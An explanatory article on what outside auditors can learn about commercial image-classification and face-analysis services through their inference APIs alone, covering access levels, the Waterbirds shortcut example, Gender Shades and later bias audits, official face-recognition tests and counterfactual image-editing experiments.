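# What an outside audit of a vision model can learn from its inference API alone

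## What an inference API returns and what an audit asks

An inference API (application programming interface) accepts an input, here an image, and returns a model's prediction but no information about how the model produced it. Companies offer these interfaces for models that tag photographs, find objects, compare faces or answer questions about a picture. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define an audit as a systematic assessment of an organisation, system or process. They include regulators, journalists and non-profit groups among auditors not hired by the company, and note that such auditors sometimes work without notifying the company and then have very little access. Like any customer, an auditor in that position can send images one after another and read the answers. Each image together with its answer is a query.

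How much an auditor can learn from queries depends on what the API returns and what kind of question the auditor is trying to answer.

### One photograph through a commercial service

Suppose a company offers a cloud-based classifier that sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds, and an auditor sends it a photograph of a gull in front of a bamboo forest. Rekognition, the image-analysis service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), can host custom classifiers like this. According to AWS, the caller names the model version and passes a PNG or JPEG image, either as encoded bytes or as a reference to a file in Amazon's storage.

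Most image classifiers work on pictures of one fixed size, so software reshapes the photograph first. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) uses a common procedure on bird photographs of this kind. It resizes each image to 256 × 256 pixels, keeps the central 224 × 224, and rescales the colour values by the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The crop discards about 23% of the picture's area, all of it at the edges, so the classifier may receive mostly bamboo if the gull stood near the edge.

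A face-analysis service may run a second model at this point. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) describes a chain in which one network finds the face, software crops and resizes it, and another network predicts attributes such as a smile or blond hair. The paper shows that earlier methods got attributes wrong because they located the face badly.

A vision model gives each label a score, often presented as a probability or confidence, and further software then filters which scores reach the customer. According to AWS's documentation, Rekognition's general image tagger has a default confidence threshold of 55%, which the caller can change, and a limit of 1,000 labels per image. AWS omits labels below the threshold rather than returning them with low scores. The caller can also list individual labels or whole categories to include or exclude.

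If the API's answer doesn't include "waterbird", the model may have relied on the bamboo, the crop may have cut off the gull, or the score may have been 54%. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot study input or output filters separately from the rest of the system. The auditor can still vary whatever the caller controls, such as the threshold or the framing of the photograph, and this sometimes makes one explanation much more likely than the others. But the auditor cannot separate the effects of the steps that the provider keeps fixed. For some purposes this matters little, because the people whose photographs the service processes are also affected by the whole chain, not by the model alone.

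### Kinds of answer

A single API can return several kinds of result. The published response format for Google Cloud's Vision service has separate fields for faces, landmarks, logos, labels, located objects and text, and the caller can cap the number of results of each type in the request. The table lists the main forms an answer can take, with invented values for the gull.

| Form of answer | Example | What the auditor loses |
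|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | waterbird 0.55, landbird 0.45 | The internal features behind the scores |
| Top few scores | The five highest of 1,000 labels | Every score below the cut |
| Label only | "waterbird" | How close the decision was |
| Boxes | A rectangle around the gull, marked "bird" | Whether pixels outside the rectangle influenced the label |
| Face-similarity score | 0.91 for a pair of portraits | Which facial features, and which of the two pictures, moved the number |
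| Free text | "A gull standing in a forest" | Scores, and a fixed list of labels to count |

The full set of scores is the most informative of these, but an auditor has to know how the service computes them. A classifier that must pick one class usually computes an internal value zₖ for each class and turns these values into scores with the softmax function, which divides exp(zₖ) by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. The scores add up to one, so if the only classes are "waterbird" and "landbird", one score falls whenever the other rises. A tagger can instead score each label separately. In a sample response from an older version of its documentation, AWS gives flower, plant and tulip 99.0562% each for the same picture. Neither method guarantees that labels with a score of 90% are right nine times in ten.

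An auditor with label-only access (an API that returns the chosen label without scores) can't see effects too small to change the label. If a forest background lowers the gull's waterbird score from 0.95 to 0.55, the label stays the same, and only an auditor with scores can see the change. A threshold also hides differences in scores. At its default threshold, Rekognition omits the waterbird label whether the score is 54% or 2%. If the scores for one group of images cluster just below the threshold, the service will miss nearly all of those images, but a slightly lower threshold would catch most of them. An error rate from such a service therefore means little unless the auditor reports the threshold with it.

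When an API returns free text, someone has to decide whether "a white seabird among trees" counts as "waterbird", and a chat model may word its reply differently the next time. If the model adds that it recognised the gull by its beak, that explanation is another output and doesn't let the auditor observe the computation.

### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues take three terms from security and software testing. Black-box access lets an auditor only choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the values of some inner neurons. White-box access covers the whole model: its weights, its activations (the values that inner units take for a given image), its gradients (how the output would shift under small changes to the pixels or weights), and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). They add "de facto white-box" access, which lets an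 auditor run any procedure on the model indirectly but not copy its parameters.

Their other addition, outside-the-box access, covers information about how a company made the system and how people use it, such as training data, source code, documentation and findings from internal tests. It is separate from white-box access rather than a higher level of it, since someone who has every weight of the bird classifier may never have seen one of its training photographs. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and having the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component.

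Both papers classify the probabilities behind an answer as grey-box information. But commercial image taggers return a score with each label to every customer, so an auditor who reads the score has used only black-box access. Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur call it the minimum.

### The Waterbirds example

The landbird and waterbird classifier is a standard test case in research. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built its dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training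 set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird over land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often over land and over water, so there are enough examples to measure the combinations that are rare in training.

Sagawa and colleagues then trained ResNet50, a widely used image network, in the standard way, which minimises the average error. It classified every training photograph correctly. On test photographs, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) found the same pattern in its own training run and identified waterbirds over land as the group that fails. The average is high partly because Sagawa and colleagues weighted the four groups by their share of the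 training set. Waterbirds over land make up 1.2% of that set, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by only 1.2 points.

A group gap is the difference in an error rate, or in the rate of a given output, between two groups of people or images, such as waterbirds over land and waterbirds over water. Its size depends on the test images as well as the model. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group without changing the group's definition. Most of the training methods it compared lost worst-group accuracy, one by about 34.7%. The paper also uses a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, so some apparent errors on the original data may be labelling errors.

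*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Auditors also use the word for the feature behind such a rule. This feature predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, such as the background in Waterbirds. A group gap alone does not prove that a model uses a shortcut, because a gull might just be harder to see against a forest. The evidence is stronger if the model also labels landbirds over water "waterbird", and stronger still if changing only the background flips the label for the same bird.

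A learned concept is a visual property that can be named in words and that affects a model's output for a class. If the waterbird score rises when there is open water in the picture, open water is a learned concept of the classifier, and also a shortcut. Webbed feet could be a learned concept without being a shortcut, since they are part of the bird.

For faces, the usual counterpart is CelebA, assembled by Liu and colleagues. It holds 202,599 images of 10,177 people, with each image labelled for 40 yes-or-no attributes, according to *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018). Sagawa and colleagues trained a hair-colour classifier on 162,770 of these images, only 1,387 of which show blond men. Its test accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% for the worst combination of hair colour and gender.

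### Behaviour, mechanism and origin

An auditor who suspects that the bird classifier relies on backgrounds can ask about its behaviour, such as whether it fails on waterbirds over land. The auditor can also ask about mechanism, such as which internal feature carries the background from the pixels to the answer, or about origin, such as which training images caused the failure.

Whether queries can settle a question at all depends on a condition that Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, state precisely. They represent a property by a function s that assigns each model h in some class H of possible models a number between 0 and 1, with 0 for a model that lacks the property. The property is testable if, for any two models h₁ and h₂ in H,

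h₁(x) = h₂(x) for every input x implies s(h₁) = s(h₂).

If two models give the same output for every image but differ in a property, an auditor cannot determine from any number of queries which of the two is behind the API.

The behaviour question meets the condition. Two classifiers that give the same answer to every image make the same errors on any correctly labelled collection, such as photographs of waterbirds over land, so their error rates are equal. Yadav and colleagues prove the corresponding result for feature sensitivity. They take pairs of inputs that are identical except in one feature, such as the same gull over forest and over ocean, and define feature sensitivity as the share of pairs for which the model's two predictions differ. Models that agree on all inputs give the same predictions for every pair, so their shares are equal. The condition requires agreement on all inputs,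 though, and what an auditor can conclude from a finite number of them is a separate problem.

Yadav and colleagues write the definition for models that return one of two labels. For a richer API, "the same answer" has to mean that everything the API returns is the same, so what an audit can test depends on what the API returns. An audit can test whether the classifier is less confident about gulls over forest if the service returns all class scores, but not if it returns only labels, because two models can agree on every label and still have quite different confidence.

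Questions about mechanism fail the condition for neural networks in general. Suppose that unit 7 in some hidden layer responds to forest backgrounds and unit 12 to beaks. Swapping the two units along with all their incoming and outgoing connections produces a network that computes the same function, but now unit 12 responds to forest backgrounds. Asking whether one unit or many respond to the background does not help much, because an engineer can insert a linear layer that mixes the features and a second one that undoes the mixing without changing any answer. Liu and colleagues studied the hidden neurons of their face network by sorting face images by how strongly a given neuron reacted and averaging the images in each group. They found that some neurons tracked gender or race, but their method needs the activations, which an inference API does not return. Similarly, if two chains of processing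 steps around the model give identical answers, queries cannot show whether a failure arises in the crop or in the network.

The result depends on the class H. A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and returns a label based on the sign of the total. For this class, Yadav and colleagues show that responsive pairs exist for a feature exactly when its weight is not zero. An auditor who knew that the hidden model was linear could therefore infer something about its internals from its answers, namely whether it gives a feature any weight. Auditors of commercial vision models rarely know this much about the model's form.

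A model's outputs alone cannot establish its origin, for a more basic reason. Origin is a fact about how somebody trained the model, and different training sets can produce the same function. A support vector machine, for instance, is a classifier whose boundary depends only on the training examples nearest to it, so removing an example far from the boundary leaves every answer unchanged. Yadav and colleagues likewise describe privacy and data deletion as properties of the learning algorithm, not the model, and place them outside the reach of their method. Outputs can still provide statistical evidence about the training data, but only with added assumptions about how models of that kind usually behave after training.

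The training photographs alone would not answer the origin question either. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same network on the same 4,795 images with different procedures. With the ordinary objective, accuracy in the worst group was 60.0% after full training, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% after a single pass through the data. With an objective that minimises the worst group's error instead of the average error, accuracy in that group was 86.0% after a single pass. Every run used the same 56 photographs of waterbirds over land, so an answer has to include the training procedure as well as the images.

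## Tests of commercial services on labelled photographs

A group gap depends only on a model's answers, so an outsider can measure it through an inference API. Researchers have measured such gaps in services that analyse faces, tag images and recognise objects, mostly with no more access than any developer has.

### From photographs to a group gap

An auditor starts by collecting photographs that the provider had no part in choosing, and labels each with the correct answer, such as the person's gender, and a group, such as the person's skin type. The auditor then sends all the photographs to the service under the same settings and calculates the share of wrong answers in each group. Having similar numbers of photographs from each group helps, even if the groups are not equally common among the service's users, because the difference in error rates between groups is hard to measure precisely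 when one group is small.

Suppose a service gets 2 of 200 photographs wrong in one group and 20 of 200 wrong in another. The error rates are 1% and 10%, so the gap is 9 percentage points. A fresh set of 400 photographs would give a somewhat different gap just by chance. The usual measure of that variation is the standard error, which for error rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ photographs is

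√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = √[(0.01 × 0.99)/200 + (0.10 × 0.90)/200] ≈ 0.022.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured gap, from about 4.6 to 13.4 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, but the true gap could be about half the measured one. With 100 photographs per group and the same error rates, the interval would run from 2.8 to 15.2 points.

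The formula is unreliable when a group contains very few errors. It also treats photographs as independent, so the result looks too precise if an audit set contains many pictures of the same few people. It covers only a single comparison, so an auditor who wants to compare many subgroups needs many more photographs.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) applied this design to the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese computer-vision service, in April and May 2017. The face collections then available were badly suited to the purpose. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of this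 set.

Three annotators, including the two authors, labelled each face for gender and for skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology. A dermatologist then decided the final skin types. The audit used skin type rather than race because people in one racial category can have very different skin tones, and because the categories vary between countries. A skin type judged from a photograph can easily be off by one point, so the authors merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker" and picked countries from opposite ends of the scale. For gender, the annotators relied on names, titles and appearance, and used only the two labels that the services offered. An error in this audit therefore means that the service's label differed from the label given by people who had seen the portrait and the name.

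The table gives the percentage of each group that each service misclassified in 2017. The last two columns give the difference in error rate between the best and worst groups, in 2017 and in an August 2018 retest.

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 33.8 | 3.6 |
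| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 34.4 | 16.7 |

The overall error rates were 6.3% for Microsoft, 10.0% for Face++ and 12.1% for IBM, and darker-skinned women accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Sampling error cannot explain gaps this large between the error rates for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's gap, measured on about 271 darker-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men, has an uncertainty interval of roughly 16 to 26 percentage points.

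The paper defines these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which normally means the share of wrong answers among the faces that a service classified as female. But its figures are consistent only if the rate is the share of women whom the service classified as male. For Face++, misclassifying 21.3% of the 566 women and 0.7% of the 704 men gives about 125 errors, which matches the overall rate of 10%. Under the usual definition, the overall rate would be about 12%.

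Microsoft and Face++ returned only a gender label. IBM also returned a confidence score, which was close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. None of the three let the caller change the threshold between "male" and "female", so the auditors could not check whether a different one would have spread the errors more evenly.

The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, so differences between the photographs, rather than between the people, might have caused the gaps in accuracy. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and consistent in pose and lighting and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Face++ and IBM misclassified 36.0% and 33.1% of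 darker-skinned women, respectively, and at most 5.7% of any other group.

The South African subset contains only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and zero errors among 27 people is compatible with a true error rate of about 11%. That is still well below the rates for darker-skinned women, so differences between countries' portraits cannot be the whole explanation. However, the South African portraits could themselves differ in quality by skin tone, because default camera settings often expose lighter skin better.

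The gap also does not show why the classifiers failed. The paper suggests that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were less common in the training data, which none of the companies described. A model that responds to skin tone and one that responds to hair length could produce the same four error rates on these portraits, so an auditor would have to alter the photographs to tell them apart.

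### Retests and tasks that nobody had audited

The auditors sent *Gender Shades* to the three companies in December 2017, with the company names removed. All three released new versions of their services, and on 21 August 2018 the auditors repeated the test with the same portraits. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, depending on the service. They also tested two companies that the paper had not covered. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos, a smaller face-recognition company, misclassified 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

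The retest is some evidence that public audits lead companies to fix their products, but nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so it is unclear whether they had been improving too. The retest also left out faces that a service failed to detect. If a service misses more faces in one group than in another, leaving them out makes the gap between the groups look smaller than it is for users.

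An audit's result can depend heavily on the scoring rule. IBM rebuilt the audit set and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women with its new model, while the outside retest found 16.97%. IBM counted only answers with a confidence above 99%, whereas the outside auditors counted every answer, as a developer who uses the returned label would.

A provider can also improve on a known test without improving elsewhere. The auditors had not shared the portraits with any company before the retest, but the paper named the six parliaments, whose websites are public. A company could have collected the same faces or tuned its model on similar frontal portraits. This makes a better result on the same set hard to interpret, so testing new photographs and new tasks is more informative.

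*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on several tasks in October 2019. The test set covered 80 celebrities, 20 for each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin, with 10 smiling and 10 non-smiling photographs of each person. Earlier public audits had tested Microsoft and Amazon on gender, but had not tested Clarifai. On that task, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst group was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. On age, which the earlier audits had not covered, the differences were 29.5 points for Microsoft, 29.1 for Amazon and 11.2 for Clarifai.

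Raji and colleagues take this as a sign that companies may fix only the tasks that auditors test in public. The results fit that reading, but three companies are too few to establish it. The age result also has weaknesses. The researchers calculated each person's age from their date of birth and the date on the uploaded photograph, so a photograph uploaded years after it was taken would be labelled with the wrong age. If such delays were more common for some groups, they would add to the gap. The researchers also took ethnicity from fan websites and checked skin type by eye. Each group's 400 photographs show only 20 people, so the formula for the interval would greatly overstate the precision.

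A more recent test also covered age and gender, but with a different kind of access. TikTok and Instagram run some of their vision models on the user's phone. In *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels* (2024), West, Thiemt and colleagues traced the apps' calls to these models and fed in their own images. This let them read outputs that the apps do not show to users, such as the age and gender predictions that TikTok stored in an encrypted file. On FairFace, a public set of labelled faces, TikTok's age predictions failed badly for people under 19, and its gender predictions were less reliable for Black people. Testers limited to a provider's public API could not have examined these models.

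### Tags without a fixed list of answers

A gender classifier returns one of two answers, but an image tagger returns a few words from a vocabulary that the provider may not publish. The tagger can describe one person as "woman, portrait" and another as "face, hair, smile" without making an error about either, so auditors need a way to compare groups that doesn't rely on error rates.

In *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019) tested taggers from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, Imagga, Microsoft and IBM (Watson), each on the same 597 photographs, which varied little apart from the person shown. The photographs came from the Chicago Face Database, which psychologists created for research on stereotyping. Everyone in it wears the same grey T-shirt and poses in the same neutral way. The set has 307 women and 290 men, whom the database lists as Asian,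 Black, Latino or White. The researchers sorted the tags by theme. They counted a service as having identified someone as a man if it returned more masculine than feminine tags, and as a woman if it returned more feminine than masculine tags.

The services differed widely in how accurately they tagged gender. Imagga identified 98% of the men correctly but almost none of the women, because it gave masculine tags to most people. Microsoft identified 98% of the men and 4% of the women, and it added the tag "necktie" to all three of the paper's sample portraits of women, who were wearing grey T-shirts. Amazon identified 87% of the women but only 23% of the men. Google gave no clear gender for 439 of the 597 people. Its feminine tags were always right, but it identified only 3% of the women. Clarifai and Watson were more balanced between men and women, but both were less likely to use the right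 gender tags for Black people than for Asian people.

Tags such as "attractive" or "intelligence" have no correct answer, so Kyriakou and colleagues compared how often each group received them. Imagga used words about attractiveness for 98% of the photographs and Clarifai for 72%, and both used them more for women. Clarifai gave such tags less often to Black people than to the other groups. It gave the tag "intelligence" to 55 people, 53 of them men. Clothing and pose are constant across the photographs, so they can hardly explain these differences, but hairstyle, facial expression and make-up may vary between the groups.

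A tagger can also return only true statements and still treat groups differently. Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, give this a precise form, which they call conditional demographic parity. For images with the same content, a service should return a given label equally often for each group:

P(label | content, women) = P(label | content, men).

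If men and women in a set of photographs wear suits equally often, a labelling service should apply the label "suit" equally often to both. One study tested Google Cloud Vision on the official portraits of members of the US Congress, who all have the same job and sit for the same kind of picture. More than half of the women received the label "hairstyle", but only a tiny share of the men did, although the study counted women as only about 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair. After adjustment for race, age and party, women received an estimated 5.3 labels about their physical traits on average and men 1.8. Men received 4.7 labels about occupations and women 3.

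Amazon's tagger had similar tendencies on the same portraits. It used "attorney" and "executive" for men and "girl" and "kid" for women, although nobody in the set was under 34. Microsoft's service returned "cake" and "kitchen" for some portraits of women that contained neither.

Google's service also had a separate function that located people in a picture and marked them as men or women. It found 85.8% of the congressmen in their portraits and 75.5% of the congresswomen. Schwemmer and colleagues then tried it on 9,250 pictures that the politicians had posted on Twitter. Paid online workers judged who was in the pictures, and the service found 45.3% of the men and 25.8% of the women that the workers saw. The gap between men and women was about 10 points on the portraits and about 20 on the Twitter pictures. Some of the extra 10 points may come from how people appear in the Twitter pictures,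 such as women standing more often at the edge of a group. An auditor who used only the portraits would still have underestimated how often the service overlooks women in ordinary use.

### Household objects in rich and poor homes

The same design works for groups of objects. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used photographs from Dollar Street, a project that documents everyday life at different incomes. The photographs come from 264 homes in 54 countries, each labelled with the object, the country and the household's monthly income. The researchers dropped abstract categories such as "most loved item", leaving 117 kinds of object. In February 2019 they tested five commercial services (from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM) and one model trained on public images. People in the United States judged whether any of a system's top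 five labels matched the object.

All six systems were more accurate on objects from richer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. Amazon's accuracy was about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. Each income band held about 2,370 photographs, so chance explains little of the overall pattern, though the photographs in each band came from far fewer homes.

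All six systems labelled one photograph of soap as food, with suggestions such as cheese, bread and turmeric. DeVries and colleagues argue that such mistakes arise because the same kind of object can look different in different countries, or can appear in an unfamiliar place, as when a toothbrush is kept in a home without a bathroom. They also examined three public image collections and found few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. Poor coverage in the training data is therefore a plausible cause, but they could not see what the commercial services had trained on.

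The labels may cause some of the gap. Dollar Street names some objects by their purpose, so "refrigerator" can refer to a clay pot that a family uses to keep things cool. A service that answers "pot" is then marked wrong even though it identified the object correctly. Such labels are likely to be more common for poor households, which would lower measured accuracy there even for a very good model. Later researchers nevertheless found a similar income gap on Dollar Street photographs with CLIP, a newer model that matches images with text.

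### Official tests of face recognition

Face recognition compares faces instead of describing them, and public bodies can often test it with better access than outside researchers have. Developers submit compiled software to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs it on photographs the developers do not see. Developers therefore cannot train on the test set, and NIST knows that the same program answered every query. A 2019 NIST study of 189 algorithms measured how often they wrongly matched photographs of two different people. These false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for Caucasian faces, depending on the algorithm, and the rates were often highest for African-American women. The improvements in gender classification a year earlier therefore did not guarantee similar improvements in face matching.

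The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software that UK police use to search the Police National Database for a face. The Home Office commissioned the test and published the report in December 2025. The software, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, compares a picture of an unknown person with stored photographs and returns a list of candidates. A score threshold can limit the list to close matches.

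The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who came mostly from agencies for actors and extras and included some police cadets under 18. The volunteers stated their own ethnicity, so annotators did not have to guess it from their faces. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the collection and 3,914 for people who were not.

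With no threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Gaps between groups appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold. At 0.8, searches for people who were not in the collection returned a false candidate for 0.04% of White subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. A threshold of 0.9 produced no false candidates, but the software found the right person for only 87% of Black subjects, compared with 91% of White and 98% of Asian subjects. The threshold therefore determines which kind of error differs between groups, and a test at a single threshold would have missed one of them.

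The 9.9% figure comes from 60 Black women with about ten photographs each, so it is less precise than the number of searches suggests, though the laboratory found the difference from Black men statistically significant. The absence of false candidates at 0.9 may not carry over to police work either, because every additional photograph in a database is another chance for a false match. The police database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. That is about a hundred times as many as in the test.

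The National Physical Laboratory notes that such errors mainly affect people whose photographs are already in the database, since some groups are more likely to appear on a list of candidates. Officers review these lists, but the test did not cover how well they do this. Police run an estimated 25,000 searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

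### What providers and police did afterwards

After *Gender Shades*, IBM and Microsoft attributed the improvement in their gender classifiers largely to better and more diverse data. The retest confirmed that the error rates had fallen, but outsiders could not check the companies' explanation because the new training sets and other changes to the models were not public.

Some companies withdrew functions instead. Google removed the function that labelled people as men or women, as Schwemmer and colleagues report. It had earlier dealt with the "gorillas" tag in a similar way. Google Photos applied that tag to a picture of two Black people in 2015, and Google eventually removed it from its database, according to Kyriakou and colleagues. Withdrawing a label prevents one kind of harmful answer, but it also prevents auditors from measuring how often the model makes the underlying error. The model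 may still confuse the same images internally or treat men and women differently when it chooses other labels.

In June 2020, after the protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market and shut down its API. Amazon paused police use of its face recognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it.

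In the British case, the Home Office's *Summary* of the test states that the department has bought a replacement algorithm, which police can use at settings with no significant variation between groups. Operational testing was due in early 2026, and police have reissued their training and guidance, according to the *Summary*. On 4 December 2025 the Home Office published another *Summary* (2025), which covers the same laboratory's separate evaluation of an Idemia algorithm intended for a new national face-matching service.

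According to Liberty Investigates, documents show that the bias in the existing system had been known for more than a year, and that police forces had successfully argued against a fix because the fix produced fewer potential suspects. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said that the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

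## Experiments that change one thing in an image

Tests on labelled photographs showed that commercial gender classifiers failed most often on darker-skinned women, but they did not show whether skin tone, hairstyle or lighting caused the errors. An auditor can separate such causes by altering a photograph and sending both versions to the service. A counterfactual pair is two images meant to differ in only one property, such as the same gull over forest and over ocean.

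### What an edit can establish

Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, object that earlier audits of commercial services could not control for every difference between the photographs they compared. More photographs of the same kind make the estimate of a gap between men and women more precise, but they don't separate the effect of gender from that of other features that vary with it in those photographs.

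The two images in a counterfactual pair differ only by an edit the auditor made. If the service always gives the same answer to the same file, any difference between its answers to the two versions must come from that edit. The auditor can see both answers for every image, which few experiments on people allow. In a drug trial, for example, researchers cannot give a patient the drug and withhold it at the same time, so they have to compare groups of patients.

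However, the experiment shows only the effect of the whole edit. Replacing ocean with forest also changes the picture's colours, its brightness and the contrast around the bird's outline. To conclude that the forest changed the label, the auditor has to show that these side effects did not, and most objections to such experiments concern this step. Some services give different answers for the same file, as chat models often do. The auditor then has to send the unedited picture several times to measure how much the answers vary on their own.

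### Counting the labels that change

Suppose an auditor pastes 1,000 waterbirds over ocean and then over forest, with a different bird in each pair. The service labels 840 of them "waterbird" over ocean. When forest replaces ocean, 60 labels change from "waterbird" to "landbird" and 20 change from "landbird" to "waterbird", which leaves 800 waterbirds. The net effect is 40 in 1,000, or 4 percentage points. If b labels change one way and c the other way in n pairs, the standard error of the net effect is

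√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √(80 − 1.6) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0089.

The 95% interval is therefore 4 points plus or minus about 1.7. If the auditor had instead compared 1,000 birds over ocean with 1,000 other birds over forest and found the same rates of 84% and 80%, the margin would have been about 3.4 points, because differences between the birds add noise to an unpaired comparison. Matching the precision of the paired comparison would take nearly four times as many photographs.

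The net effect is 4 points, but the edit changed the labels of 80 images. Yadav and colleagues define feature sensitivity as the share of pairs with different predictions, which is 8% here. If 40 labels had changed each way, the net effect would be zero and the sensitivity would still be 8%. In an audit of a service that judges people, 80 people would then have received a different answer because of the edit, even though neither version did better overall.

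Some of the 80 changes may have little to do with forests, since an image close to the boundary between two labels can change label after almost any edit. The auditor can check this by replacing one forest with another. If that swap also changes 50 labels in 1,000, general instability explains much of the 8%. But instability alone would rarely produce a split as uneven as 60 to 20.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Placing a thousand birds over one forest photograph gives a precise estimate of that photograph's effect but very little information about forests in general.

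### People in a dress shop and a garage

Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020), in *To "See" is to Stereotype*, applied this design to commercial image taggers. They took the 597 portraits from their earlier audit, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt, and pasted each person onto eight backgrounds to make 4,776 composites. They expected people to associate four of the scenes with women (a wedding dress shop, a baby nursery, a home kitchen and a kindergarten classroom) and four with men (a mechanic's garage, a professional kitchen, a sports bar and a university classroom).

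To check this, they asked online workers to rate the empty scenes from 0 (feminine) to 10 (masculine). The median rating was 0 for the dress shop and 9 for the garage, but 5 for both classrooms, so two of the eight scenes did not match the researchers' expectation. Auditors can use ratings like these to check cheaply whether an edit changes what they meant to change.

In December 2019 the researchers sent the pictures to five services. The table shows how many people each service's tags identified as women, men or neither, by the same rule as in the earlier audit. The correct numbers are 307, 290 and 0.

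| Service | White background | Dress shop | Garage | Sports bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 329 / 67 / 201 | 9 / 46 / 542 | 0 / 208 / 389 | 31 / 43 / 523 |
| Clarifai | 128 / 359 / 110 | 370 / 115 / 112 | 17 / 404 / 176 | 250 / 307 / 40 |
| Imagga | 1 / 465 / 131 | 1 / 238 / 358 | 0 / 446 / 151 | 0 / 184 / 413 |
| Microsoft | 13 / 434 / 150 | 75 / 109 / 413 | 2 / 451 / 144 | 71 / 402 / 124 |
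| IBM (Watson) | 127 / 141 / 329 | 0 / 0 / 597 | 0 / 0 / 597 | 0 / 0 / 597 |

Clarifai identified 370 people as women in the dress shop and 17 in the garage. The same people appeared in both scenes, so the change of scene altered the result for at least 353 of them. It also changed Clarifai's F1 score for women, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that combines the share of women the service finds with the share of its "woman" answers that are right. The score was 0.59 on the white background, 0.88 in the dress shop and 0.10 in the garage.

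The researchers acknowledge that a person pasted onto a scene looks unlike a real photograph. This is a problem for comparisons with the white background, but less so for comparing the dress shop with the garage, since both pictures are composites. It could still affect that comparison if the software that cut out the people left a pale fringe that shows up more against one scene than the other. The researchers checked the cut-outs by eye for leftover background.

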